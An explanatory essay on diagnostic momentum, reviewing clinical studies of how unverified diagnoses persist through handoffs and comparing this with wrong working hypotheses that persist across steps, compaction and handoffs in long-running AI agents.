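# Diagnostic momentum in medicine and persistent error in long-running AI agents

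## What is diagnostic momentum, and what would be its counterpart in an AI agent?

Diagnostic momentum occurs when people grow more confident in a diagnosis as they repeat it and pass it on, beyond what the evidence supports. A doctor writes down a guess, a colleague copies it into the next note, and a few transfers later everyone treats the patient as having the disease, although nobody has checked. The term comes from work on diagnostic error. AI agents, language models that work on a task over many steps, also write down guesses, build on them and pass them along in short summaries, so a mistaken belief might become accepted as fact in much the same way.

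### A case of suspected plexopathy

*Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* (Jackson, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who came to hospital in April 2026 after two days of weakness, pain and tingling in her left leg. She had survived three gunshot wounds in April 2022. Scans of her brain and spine showed only a minimal disc protrusion, and her blood tests showed only a raised enzyme level that her doctors judged nonspecific. They suspected an autoimmune plexopathy, an inflammation of the network of nerves that serves the leg, and gave her high-dose steroids. Her leg briefly moved better, then grew weaker. She did not respond to five days of intravenous immunoglobulin (antibodies pooled from donors) or six days of plasmapheresis (removal and replacement of blood plasma).

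Her doctors then transferred her to a tertiary centre, a hospital with more specialists. Doctors there found that her strength fluctuated and that her numbness did not follow the anatomy of the nerves. Their leading explanation was now functional neurological disorder (FND), in which the nervous system produces real, involuntary symptoms without structural damage that would explain them. Yet they discharged her with "suspected plexopathy of the lumbosacral plexus" and recorded their suspicion of FND in only one line: "Query functional symptoms given many previous trauma." The rehabilitation unit that admitted her had to identify FND independently, from a psychological evaluation and a positive Hoover's sign (the weak leg presses down with normal force while the patient lifts the other one). The unit's doctors did not learn that the tertiary centre had also suspected FND until they consulted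 the doctors there.

The case is a weaker example of momentum than it looks. The patient received steroids, immunoglobulin and plasmapheresis before the transfer, according to Jackson and colleagues' own chronology, so the tertiary team's failure to share its suspicion cannot explain the treatment for plexopathy, although they conclude that it does. The diagnosis also stayed labelled "suspected" throughout, and the next team overturned it. Jackson and colleagues discuss momentum mainly as a future danger, in which another emergency department, in a later April, opens a record that lists plexopathy. They had no direct contact with the treating neurologists, and they allow that uncertainty may explain the wording of the discharge summary. The case shows only that doctors escalated treatment on a diagnosis no test had confirmed, and that at discharge they kept the diagnosis the specialists doubted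 and mentioned the explanation the specialists favoured only tentatively.

### Croskerry's catalogue, and three neighbouring errors

Jackson and colleagues take the term from Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician. Croskerry's *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (2002) catalogued thirty biases and failed rules of thumb, among them "diagnosis momentum", the tendency for a diagnosis to become established without adequate evidence. It typically starts with someone's opinion, not necessarily a clinician's. A relative suggests a cause to the patient, the patient repeats it to a paramedic, the paramedic tells a nurse, and by the time a physician hears it the guess may look almost certain. Diagnoses, he writes, "may gather momentum without gathering verification". He grants that a label is convenient shorthand, but anyone who adopts it also inherits someone else's thinking. A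 shorter catalogue followed in *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them* (2003). In the version reprinted in Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, labels become "stickier and stickier" until a possibility becomes definite and every alternative is excluded.

Croskerry described diagnostic momentum but did not measure it. His 2002 entry on it cites one reference, compared with seven for confirmation bias. How well experiments on clinicians support the idea is a separate question.

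Three of momentum's neighbours are easy to confuse with it, and another case helps to pull them apart. Mull, Reilly and Myers (2015), in *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'*, follow a breathless, coughing patient through an American hospital. The emergency resident had a raised pro-BNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart), a chest radiograph that a trainee radiologist had provisionally read as congestion, and very little time. Three things could have gone wrong in that resident's head alone:

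- Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards, for instance by fixing on the radiograph.
- Premature closure means settling on an answer before doing enough to test it. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, describe it as deciding without enough information to rule out other causes.
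- Confirmation bias means seeking or favouring evidence that supports the current belief. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* defines it by reference to a "working hypothesis", of which a diagnosis is one example. Here it would mean dwelling on the pro-BNP and passing over the patient's weight loss.

Diagnostic momentum needs a diagnosis to be repeated or passed on, and here that happened at the handoff (the transfer of a case or task, with responsibility for it, to someone else). The emergency resident described a woman with "heart failure being admitted for a heart failure exacerbation", which gave her a history of heart disease that nobody had confirmed. The night resident had six other admissions and could not ask for details because the emergency resident's shift had ended. The problem list that went to the day team contained heart failure but no differential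 diagnosis (the list of conditions that could still explain the findings). It also contained a note that the pro-BNP blood test and the radiograph confirmed heart failure as the likely diagnosis, although these were the same results that had prompted the guess a few hours before.

On the third day, two junior residents suggested a lung disease, and the attending physician dismissed the idea. On the fourth day, the patient's old medication lists arrived and showed she had been taking infliximab, a drug that suppresses the immune system. A delayed heart scan came back normal. She died about two weeks later, and an autopsy found tuberculosis.

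Even in a case this clear, anchoring and diagnostic momentum are hard to separate. In their table of biases, Mull and colleagues use the missing differential diagnosis as an example of both. In practice, an observer can establish anchoring from one clinician's reasoning, but showing momentum requires comparing two moments and finding that the later statement is firmer though the evidence is the same.

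### Why provisional labels are necessary

Doctors should still make working diagnoses, the provisional explanations on which they treat patients, because these guide their investigations. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie explain that clinicians choose questions and tests to rule some conditions in and others out. Without a candidate in mind, they have little reason to order one test over another. They also have to work quickly. An emergency physician may be responsible for ten patients at once and, by Croskerry's estimate, may make hundreds of small decisions about each one who needs a full work-up. Croskerry acknowledges that anchoring is often an effective strategy. *Consequences of a Diagnostic Label* reports that a label can bring patients validation, support and access to treatment, as well as harms such as distress and a preference for invasive treatment.

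A label that persists is not necessarily wrong. Mull and colleagues' review cites one study in which 6% of admitting diagnoses were incorrect, and error rates of up to 12% in emergency departments. At those rates, most labels that last through a hospital stay do so because they are correct, and a team that reopened every label at every shift change would do a lot of work for little benefit. Some diseases are misdiagnosed far more often, however, and the review gives a rate of 50% for pulmonary tuberculosis. Growing confidence can also be justified, as it would have been if the heart scan had shown a failing heart.

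### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions, using software tools such as a command line, file editor or web browser, and reading the results. In each cycle, the model writes a little reasoning and a command, and a surrounding program runs the command and returns the output. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, call each cycle a step, consisting of a thought, an action and an observation. The full sequence of steps in a run is a trajectory. In the software-repair tasks they studied, trajectories averaged 28 steps, and the longest in their whole collection had 200.

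The model carries information from one step to the next only as text, either in its context window (the text it can process at once) or in files it can reopen. A guess from step 6 is therefore still there at step 40, where it looks the same as the facts around it.

The window also fills up as tool output, reasoning and messages accumulate. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) points out that recall becomes less accurate even before the window reaches its limit. The common remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a short summary so that the agent can keep working. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service that does this automatically as the window nears its limit, and OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an equivalent that takes in a full window and returns a compacted one. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) calls the instance that continues from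 the summary the "successor". Much like the night resident with a problem list, the successor has a summary to work from and nobody to ask about it.

Agents also hand work to one another. *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes how a main agent can give part of a task to subagents, which start with clean context windows and return only a condensed report. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) treats transfer between agents and compaction, in which an agent hands over to itself, as closely related problems, so it makes sense to use "handoff" for both.

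A claim can become weaker or firmer at a handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports handoffs in which a requirement that had to be met before any action became a caveat that the next agent could set aside. The FND suspicion in the discharge summary was weakened in much the same way. Momentum is the opposite change, in which a tentative claim becomes firm.

### A wrong guess about a bug

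The agent's counterpart to a working diagnosis is a working hypothesis, a provisional belief about the task that later steps build on. Agents, like doctors, need one because they cannot inspect everything. An agent chooses which files to open based on its hypothesis, and this determines what evidence it can find. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of debugging in software that runs across many machines, includes a bug report that emphasises one subsystem. Agents often narrowed their search to that subsystem's folder, where no keyword search could find the faulty file, and reached "a wrong but coherent diagnosis".

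*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such guess step by step. An agent tried to repair a bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library, and failed after 57 steps. At step 6 it adopted a wrong idea about where in the code the bug lay. It spelled the idea out in full at step 17 and made its first edit at step 23, but no error message or failing test appeared until step 31. To find where the run had gone wrong, Shen and colleagues repeatedly restarted the agent from points in its history. It solved the task in 9 of 32 attempts from just before step 6, and in none of 32 from just after. The exact step is less certain than these counts imply, because in a coarser control, with eight restarts per point and the full allowance of 100 steps per restart, the largest drop in the success rate came at step 41.

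The turn is hard to find by reading the transcript. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to act as verifiers (models that judge whether an agent's steps or results are correct) and to mark the first mistake. Three picked step 17, where the agent wrote the idea out, and the fourth picked step 49. Part of the difficulty may be deciding what counts as a mistake. Rahman and colleagues, who found that agents often fail to recover from their first mistake, define it as the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time. By that definition, a sensible guess that later proves false is not a mistake. Nor was it a mistake to suspect heart failure on the first evening in a breathless woman with a raised pro-BNP.

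### Confidence against evidence

The test for momentum in both doctors and agents is whether confidence in a belief, or reliance on it, grows faster than the evidence for it. The test includes reliance because doctors and agents don't routinely attach probabilities to what they write, but their treatments and edits are visible.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, fails this test within four steps. The agent had to set up a shared folder. It tried a command through sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, and got the reply that sudo was not found, which means only that the program is missing. At step 2 the agent wrote that it "seems" to have no sudo privileges. At step 3 it stated flatly that it lacked permission to create the folder, and at step 4 that it was blocked. Its wording grew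 firmer although the only new output was the same error message, which was evidence against the belief. The first half of the step 2 command created the folder, and the second half would run only if the first succeeded. The error came from the second half, so the agent did have permission to create the folder.

The matplotlib run is harder to classify. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success, not the agent's confidence, and their figures don't show whether the code the agent read between steps 6 and 23 seemed to support its idea. The run certainly shows a wrong belief persisting, and it may also show momentum. In the plexopathy case, the doctors' reliance on the diagnosis did grow faster than the evidence for it, since they moved from steroids to plasmapheresis with only a brief improvement to support the diagnosis. But this happened before the transfer and possibly within a single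 team.

Remedies can act on either side of the comparison. A structured handoff is meant to pass on the doubt along with the label. In a diagnostic time-out, clinicians pause to re-examine the working diagnosis, and a differential checklist shows them possible diagnoses for the complaint. A second reader is another person or model that judges the same case, with or without seeing the first judgement. All of these can work with existing evidence, whereas a new test adds to it. In the heart-failure case, two residents argued against the label on the third day using the old radiograph, but the label stayed in place until a medication list and a scan overturned it the next day.

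## How strong is the evidence that a diagnosis hardens as it is passed on?

There is fairly good evidence that doctors often act on a diagnosis they receive from someone else, that they order fewer tests for other diseases, and that some of them repeat the diagnosis if it is wrong. Diagnostic momentum also requires people to become more confident in a diagnosis as it is passed on, and hardly anyone has measured that. Most researchers have studied a single transfer, and the few direct measurements of confidence show no increase.

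### A triage note that mentions heart failure

The largest study, *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), examined the records of 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018. Every patient was already known to have heart failure and had come in short of breath. The most likely cause is worsening heart failure, but a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) can cause the same symptom and needs different treatment. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse typed in a short reason for the visit. This entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits, for example as "SOB/CHF".

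Physicians tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits when the entry mentioned heart failure, compared with 13.4% when it did not. These figures are adjusted for measured differences between the patients. When the entry mentioned heart failure, physicians also ordered more BNP tests for heart failure (78.0% of visits against 71.1%), diagnosed fewer clots in the emergency department (0.08% against 0.23%), and took 15.5 minutes longer to test for a clot when they did so. Within 30 days, though, about the same proportion of patients in both groups had a diagnosed clot (1.2% and 1.1%). Ly and colleagues infer that patients with the heart failure label were just as likely to have a clot and that their doctors found it later.

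The main weakness is that the labels were not assigned at random. The labelled patients had had heart failure for longer and had more recent admissions for it. They were also less likely to have had a previous clot, a recent cancer or a fast heart rate, all of which raise the suspicion of an embolism. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences, compared visits to the same physician, and got similar results from a smaller sample of matched patients. But the records held only four of the seven items in the Wells score, a standard tool for judging the risk of a clot. They also didn't include what a nurse might know about a patient who comes in every few months with the same problem.

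The 30-day figures partly address whether the nurses were picking out patients who really were at lower risk. If they were, fewer of those patients should have been found to have clots later. The estimated difference is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher. Even at the bottom of that range, the labelled patients' risk would be only about a fifth lower, whereas their doctors cut testing by a third.

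Ly and colleagues also can't rule out that the physicians were responding to the patient and paid little attention to the note. Someone who believes their heart failure is causing their symptoms will probably say so to the nurse and again to the doctor. This possibility matters less for momentum than for a hospital that wants to redesign its triage form, since Croskerry's own example of momentum begins with a relative's guess that the patient repeats.

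Ly and colleagues think anchoring explains few delayed diagnoses overall, and their percentages support this. The label appeared in roughly 4,400 visits, so a drop of 0.15 percentage points means that emergency physicians missed about seven patients' clots that they would otherwise have found. In the whole sample, roughly 900 clots were diagnosed only after the emergency visit. Even without the label, emergency physicians found only about one in five of the clots diagnosed within 30 days.

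The study measured how much physicians relied on a label at one moment. It didn't record how sure the nurse was or how sure the physician became. A nurse who types "SOB/CHF" may only mean that the patient has a history of heart failure. If the physician reads it as the cause of today's breathlessness, the label has hardened, but these data can't show whether that happened or whether the physician was simply thinking of heart failure more than other diseases.

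### Experiments with suggested diagnoses

Ly and colleagues could not assign the diagnostic label at random, but experimenters can. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) sent each participant alone into a room with a mannequin that was having a simulated heart attack. An experienced physician voiced the patient. The patient said his family doctor had told him by phone to go to hospital because he was having an emergency, which was either a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism, depending on the participant's group. After that, he answered questions from the same script for every participant.

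Of the 52 medical students who heard no diagnosis, 48 recognised the heart attack. Of the 52 who heard "pulmonary embolism", only 14 did, and 31 concluded that it was an embolism. Qualified physicians did better, but the wrong diagnosis still misled some of them. Of the 21 who heard no diagnosis, 20 recognised the heart attack, compared with 15 of the 23 who heard the wrong one. Six of those 23 repeated the embolism diagnosis. Meyer and colleagues had given the misled groups an extra minute to check what they had heard. The students mostly didn't use it for that, and typically asked a single question specific to embolism.

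The physicians' mistakes were less dangerous than they sound, because 21 of the 23 either reached the right diagnosis or ordered the heart tracing that would have revealed it. Meyer and colleagues also stopped the physician trial about halfway because the difference had crossed a preset threshold. Trials stopped early for this reason tend to exaggerate the effect. Still, a family doctor's opinion, relayed by the patient, misled more than half of the students within five minutes.

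A wrong suggestion can have much less effect in written cases. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this with six fictional referral letters from general practitioners to a hospital. Each medical intern read two letters that gave only the main complaint, two that suggested the right diagnosis and two that suggested a plausible wrong one. Among the 39 interns in the main analysis, average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.46 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. These differences were not statistically significant.

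The suggestions narrowed the interns' thinking a little. They listed 1.85 possible diagnoses on average when the letter suggested nothing, 1.52 after a correct suggestion and 1.42 after a wrong one. Staal and colleagues had predicted that a suggestion would raise the interns' confidence, but it barely changed: 6.23 out of 10 with no suggestion, 6.21 with a correct one and 6.36 with a wrong one. This is close to a direct test of whether doctors become surer because someone else has already named the disease, and it found that the interns did not.

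The test was small, though, with only two letters per condition, so a few odd results could strongly affect the overall result. On the letter about a painful leg, 11 of 15 interns were right after a wrong suggestion, compared with only 4 of 13 after no suggestion, probably because of chance or differences between the interns. The interns also listed their alternatives only after finishing all six cases, had no time limit and knew that no patient was waiting.

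The interns in the study by Staal and colleagues may have resisted the wrong diagnosis because the letters gave them all the findings, while Meyer's participants had to ask for them. This is more likely than Staal and colleagues' suggestion that beginners reason more deliberately than experienced doctors, since Meyer's students were much easier to mislead than the physicians. Students who asked what the chest pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to escape the wrong label. A label can do more harm when it also determines what evidence the doctor collects next, much as an agent's working hypothesis does.

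If a general practitioner is usually right, hospital doctors might trust them enough to stop checking their diagnoses. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) tested a short version of this idea. They gave 38 internal medicine residents eight written cases, each headed by a suggested diagnosis, and allowed 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. Half the residents saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first.

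The order of the suggestions made no significant difference. Residents who saw the correct suggestions first later accepted about 37% of the wrong ones, while those who saw the wrong ones first accepted about 46% of them. Van den Berge and colleagues had expected the opposite. (Their text gives an overall acceptance rate of 52% for wrong suggestions, but the scores they report work out at about 41%.) Both groups accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions. The cases were not too hard for the residents, since 15 similar participants who diagnosed them without suggestions got 82% right on the cases that would later carry a wrong one.

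So wrong suggestions probably did some harm, but getting four good ones in a row first did not increase it. Four is a short run, and the described procedure included no feedback, so the residents could judge the earlier suggestions only by their own reading of the cases. Someone who has worked with the same colleague for ten years is in a different position. Each case also came with a new suggestion, so the experiment tested trust in a source and doesn't show what happens when several people repeat the same diagnosis.

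Staal later studied the question again with more experienced participants and an eye tracker. In Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, 19 residents read 12 written cases, each with a provisional diagnosis from a supposed colleague. They were right in 57% of cases with a correct suggestion and 20% of cases with a wrong one. The gap is much larger than in the referral-letter experiment, but every case included a suggestion, so it is impossible to tell how much the correct suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones hurt.

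Confidence again barely varied, averaging between 64% and 67% whether the suggestion was right or wrong and whether the resident was right or wrong. Residents who went along with a colleague's mistake were about as sure as those who overruled it. The researchers collected these ratings after all 12 cases, when the residents saw only each patient's history again, so they could have missed a brief rise in confidence during the reading. But neither of Staal's experiments supports the idea that a suggested diagnosis makes the next doctor more certain.

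### Anchoring, confirmation or reasonable trust?

Researchers also disagree about what to call a doctor's tendency to lean towards a diagnosis somebody else has written down. Ly and colleagues describe physicians who follow a triage label as anchoring on it. Staal and colleagues, in the eye-tracking experiment, treat the gap in doctors' accuracy between right and wrong suggestions as a sign that they had induced confirmation bias.

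Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that experiments on written cases usually can't distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias. They accept the finding by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues that a diagnosis suggested by the patient shifted physicians' decisions, but dispute the explanation. In classic psychology experiments, even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor and pull people's estimates towards it. The name of a disease, by contrast, gives the doctor a hypothesis, and the doctor may then look for findings that support it and discount the rest. Either process can lead to the same wrong answer. Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues also didn't ask the physicians what they suspected before hearing the suggestion, so their experiment can't show whether it changed an existing opinion or supplied a new one.

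Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with four groups of doctors, plus a control group that receives no cue. Two of the four would receive a meaningless cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and two would receive a suggested diagnosis. Within each pair, one group would write down its own hypotheses before the cue and the other afterwards. If the meaningless cue shifted the doctors' judgement, that would be anchoring in the strict sense. They would also record which tests and questions the doctors asked for, since a doctor looking for confirmation should request tests that support the favoured diagnosis and neglect tests for other diagnoses.

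By that last criterion, the physicians in the veterans' hospitals look more like confirmers than anchorers, because they ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for clots. The eye-tracking data suggest something else, because residents who stuck with a wrong suggestion spent no longer on the findings that supported it than residents who rejected it did (2.5 seconds against 2.8). Those who rejected it spent longer on the findings that pointed to the right diagnosis, 6.3 seconds against about 4 in the other conditions. There were only 22 such readings, and a person can look at a finding without giving it much weight, so this is a hint at most.

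Martínez and Martínez are right that the final diagnosis alone can't show how a doctor reached it. But they define anchoring more narrowly than medicine usually does. Under the usual definition, an early diagnosis can be an anchor whether or not it means anything. They say the distinction matters because the two biases need different remedies, but they recommend considering alternative diagnoses for both.

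A more basic problem is that following a suggestion may not be a bias at all, because a colleague's diagnosis is evidence. Suppose that referring doctors are right nine times out of ten, which is roughly how often emergency diagnoses held up in the Swiss hospitals discussed below. The 15 unaided participants in van den Berge's pilot got about 76% of the eight cases right. They would have done better by accepting every suggestion from doctors who were right that often, without reading the case. In the experiment, half of the suggestions were wrong, so the same policy would have scored 50%. The residents had no way of knowing that the suggestions were so unreliable.

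Van den Berge and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that ignoring diagnostic suggestions in practice would be unwarranted. To show that doctors give a suggestion too much weight, an experimenter would have to tell them how reliable its source is, or find out how reliable they think it is, and then compare how much they change their minds with how much that reliability justifies. None of these experiments did so. They show that wrong suggestions mislead doctors, but wrong suggestions would also mislead a doctor who weighed every suggestion perfectly.

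### When the diagnosis changes in hospital

Some researchers study real patients rather than invented cases, comparing the diagnosis made in the emergency department with the one at discharge from hospital. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, did this for 515 patients at a hospital in Fribourg, Switzerland. They counted a change in 52 patients (10.1%). In half of these, the first diagnosis was wrong, and in the other half doctors had missed or delayed the right one. They excluded complications that arose on the ward and conditions that nobody could reasonably have identified in the emergency department, so their rate is lower than a count of every change would be.

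Patients whose diagnosis changed were more likely to move to another unit within the hospital (17% against 5.8%). They also stayed longer (9.3 days against 6.9), although this link weakened after adjustment for their other illnesses. The emergency doctors had some sense of which diagnoses would change. Each extra point of difficulty they reported on a five-point scale was associated with 42% higher odds of a change, though difficulty was not a significant predictor when Ackfeld and colleagues tested it by itself. The odds of a change were 70% lower if a specialist from another field had seen the patient in the emergency department.

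That last figure could mean several things. Specialists may be more accurate. Emergency doctors may call them for patients whose problem is already clear, such as someone with an obvious stroke who needs urgent treatment. Or, as Ackfeld and colleagues point out, the ward doctors may be less willing to challenge an expert's opinion. In that case, momentum would be causing the lower rate of change, but the data would look the same as if specialists were more accurate.

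Every study of this kind has the same difficulty. If the diagnosis changed, someone reconsidered it and succeeded in changing it, so any momentum it had was too weak to prevent the change. If it stayed the same, it may have been correct, wrong but never questioned, or doubted by doctors who left the old wording in place. In the plexopathy case, a comparison of the diagnoses before and after the specialist centre would record agreement, although the specialists doubted the label. These studies also judge earlier diagnoses against the discharge diagnosis, so a mistake that lasts until discharge counts as correct, and a hospital where nobody ever questioned a diagnosis would have a discrepancy rate of zero.

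The Fribourg sample also has weaknesses. Nearly 4,000 patients went from the emergency department to the medical wards during the study, but only 515 took part. About half of those 515 came from five doctors. A similar study in Bern by Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2019), *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay*, included most of the eligible patients and found a slightly higher rate.

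Other researchers have compared diagnoses across different kinds of transfer. *Leveraging care transitions to identify diagnostic errors in hospital medicine* covers handovers between hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating inpatients. *Diagnostic agreement between emergency medical service and emergency department physicians* compares the diagnoses of Dutch ambulance crews with those of emergency physicians. Usher, Sahni and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Discordance, Health Information Exchange, and Inter-Hospital Transfer Outcomes*, used American billing records to follow patients from one hospital to another.

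| Study | Diagnoses compared | Patients | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackfeld and colleagues | Emergency department and discharge | 515 | 10.1% |
| Hautz and colleagues | Emergency department and discharge | 755 | 12.3% |
| *Leveraging care transitions to identify diagnostic errors in hospital medicine* | Before and after a hospitalist handover | 1,011 | 18.2% |
| *Diagnostic agreement between emergency medical service and emergency department physicians* | Ambulance crew and emergency physician | 781 | 21% |
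| Usher and colleagues | Recorded conditions at two hospitals | 180,337 | 85.5% |

The rates vary so much largely because the researchers counted different things. Usher and colleagues counted any gain or loss among about 31 broad categories of illness. Their figure can't be an error rate, because it would include a patient whose second hospital just didn't record their depression. It does show that labels drop out of records as well as persist, since 47% of the patients lost at least one recorded condition when they changed hospitals.

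The hospitalist figures are more informative because they show doctors revising diagnoses around a handover, when momentum should keep a diagnosis in place. The diagnosis changed for 184 patients, and reviewers judged that 59 had suffered a diagnostic error. Handovers evidently give doctors a chance to correct a diagnosis as well as to inherit one. The study can't show how many wrong diagnoses went unrevised.

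Hautz and colleagues collected part of the missing evidence. They asked emergency doctors to rate their confidence in each diagnosis at admission and to say how typical the patient's symptoms were for it. The odds that the diagnosis would later change were three times as high when the doctor thought the symptoms atypical. At discharge, the researchers recorded the diagnosis but no confidence rating. If they had also asked the ward doctors to rate their confidence a day after admission, they could have seen whether confidence rose across the transfer and whether any new test result explained the rise.

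### Chains of three or more clinicians

Croskerry's example of diagnostic momentum involves a chain of five people, but no published study seems to have tracked how the certainty of a diagnosis changes as it passes through three or more clinicians.

The closest evidence comes from *The discrepancy between admission and discharge diagnoses* (Fatima, Shamim and colleagues, 2021), which compared the diagnoses made by emergency, admitting and discharging physicians across 537 admissions to a hospital in Karachi, Pakistan. Among the 493 patients who came through the emergency department, the emergency and admitting physicians disagreed outright in 104 cases. The admitting and discharging physicians disagreed outright in only 18 of the 537. (Many more pairs matched in part, as when "metabolic acidosis" became the more specific "diabetic ketoacidosis".) Diagnoses were therefore reversed mostly at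 the first handoff and rarely after it.

Momentum would produce this pattern, but so would admitting physicians who had more time and more test results and usually made the right diagnosis. In almost half of the admissions, the admitting and discharging physician were also the same person. The cases where a third doctor took over are more useful. The final diagnosis contradicted the emergency physician's in 17.4% of those cases, compared with 23.6% when the admitting physician stayed in charge. Momentum would lead to fewer reversals after more handoffs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fatima and colleagues also recorded only whether the diagnoses matched, so "possible meningitis" and "meningitis" would presumably count as the same.

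Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, examined 30 misdiagnoses from two emergency departments in detail, with help from the physicians involved. They identified diagnosis momentum in 10 cases, confirmation bias and premature closure in 10 each, and anchoring in 16. They call these biases "probable" because nobody can observe a bias directly.

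The count is weak evidence for several reasons. Croskerry and Campbell chose cases in which the diagnosis had failed, and they knew how each one had ended. They had no comparison group of correct diagnoses, so we can't tell how often doctors repeat a label in the same way and turn out to be right. Martínez and Martínez cite an experiment in which even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained. Croskerry and Campbell also excluded patients who had come from another hospital or department or had recently visited the same emergency department, though these patients' labels had probably been passed on the most.

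They reasonably defend the method by pointing out that written cases leave out the noise, fatigue and interruptions of an emergency department, and they cite a review in which 77% of 213 studies of medical biases relied on hypothetical cases. But their alternative has no control group, so it cannot measure how much harm the label did.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that researchers have tried to improve each kind of care transition but have not studied doing so with the explicit goal of reducing diagnostic error.

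A direct test would not be hard to design. A first clinician would read a case, estimate the probability of the leading diagnosis and write a note. A second would receive the note with the same findings, give their own estimate and write another note for a third. A comparison group would reread the findings without seeing anyone's opinion. If the probabilities rose along the chain but stayed level in the comparison group, the diagnosis would have hardened without new clinical findings. The experimenter would need to tell each clinician whether the earlier ones had assessed the case themselves or copied the label. A third doctor has good reason to be more confident when two others have reached the same diagnosis independently.

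## How can confidence grow when no new evidence arrives?

A diagnosis can come to seem more certain without new evidence if doctors count the same evidence more than once, leave out the words that expressed doubt, or don't order the test that could prove it wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the heart-failure case, doctors used the same two test results first to suggest the diagnosis and then to confirm it. A short calculation shows how much counting the same evidence twice can matter.

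Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and both are equally likely at first. The findings are 1.5 times as likely in a patient with A as in a patient with B, so the probability of A rises to 1.5 / (1.5 + 1), or 60%. The first clinician writes "A" in the notes.

The second clinician reads the same findings and also sees the label. If she treats the label as separate evidence of the same strength, she multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. If later clinicians do the same, the third counts the findings and two labels, and the nth counts the findings and n − 1 labels. The nth clinician's odds are then 1.5ⁿ to 1, and the probability is 1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ).

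| Clinician | Times counted (n) | Odds for A | Confidence in A | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.50 | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 60% |
| Third | 3 | 3.38 | 77% | 60% |
| Fourth | 4 | 5.06 | 84% | 60% |

The 69% figure is correct if the second clinician examines the patient anew and finds independent evidence that also favours A by 1.5 to 1. If her evidence favours B by the same amount, the odds return to even. A second look at the same blurred radiograph is only partly independent, because the blur may mislead both readers in the same way. Someone who sees only the label "A" written twice can't tell how much independent evidence supports it.

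Confidence rises even faster if clinicians write down how sure they are and their successors treat each figure as independent evidence. The third clinician then multiplies odds of 1.5 from the findings, 1.5 from the first clinician and 2.25 from the second, and reaches 84%. The fourth reaches 96%.

*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) analyses this mistake in a model where each person also has some private evidence. The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, and the fourth counts it four times. If the early evidence is misleading, later evidence may never outweigh it. In simulations of the paper's main example, people became fully confident in the wrong answer 11% of the time.

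### Do people really count this way?

Many people, at least outside medicine, grow more confident in a claim when several reports repeat it, even if the reports all rely on one source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four optimistic articles that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read only one article on each side.

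People who read four experts were 15 points more confident than the third group, on a 100-point scale, that the economy would improve. People who read one expert four times were 13 points more confident than the third group. They had noticed the repetition, since most could pick out which experts the articles had cited.

This may be more reasonable than it looks, because a journalist might check an expert's claim before repeating it. Yousif and colleagues therefore ran another experiment using essays that all contained the same six facts and were written by students with no expertise. The gains were 12 points for independent sources and 11 for a repeated one. In a further experiment, people did discount repetition when the information was something a witness could see directly.

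People do better when the arithmetic is easy. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018), each participant received a private number and tried to estimate the sum of their own number and those of everyone before them. When participants took turns, they only had to add their number to the latest estimate, and 75% did so. When four people moved at once, several later estimates included the same early numbers, and participants had to subtract some estimates to avoid counting those numbers repeatedly. They subtracted in only 16% of the cases where they should have, and on average they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

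A shift handoff resembles the easy version. The hard version is more like a ward where a cardiologist, a lung specialist and a pharmacist all read the same admission note before writing their own.

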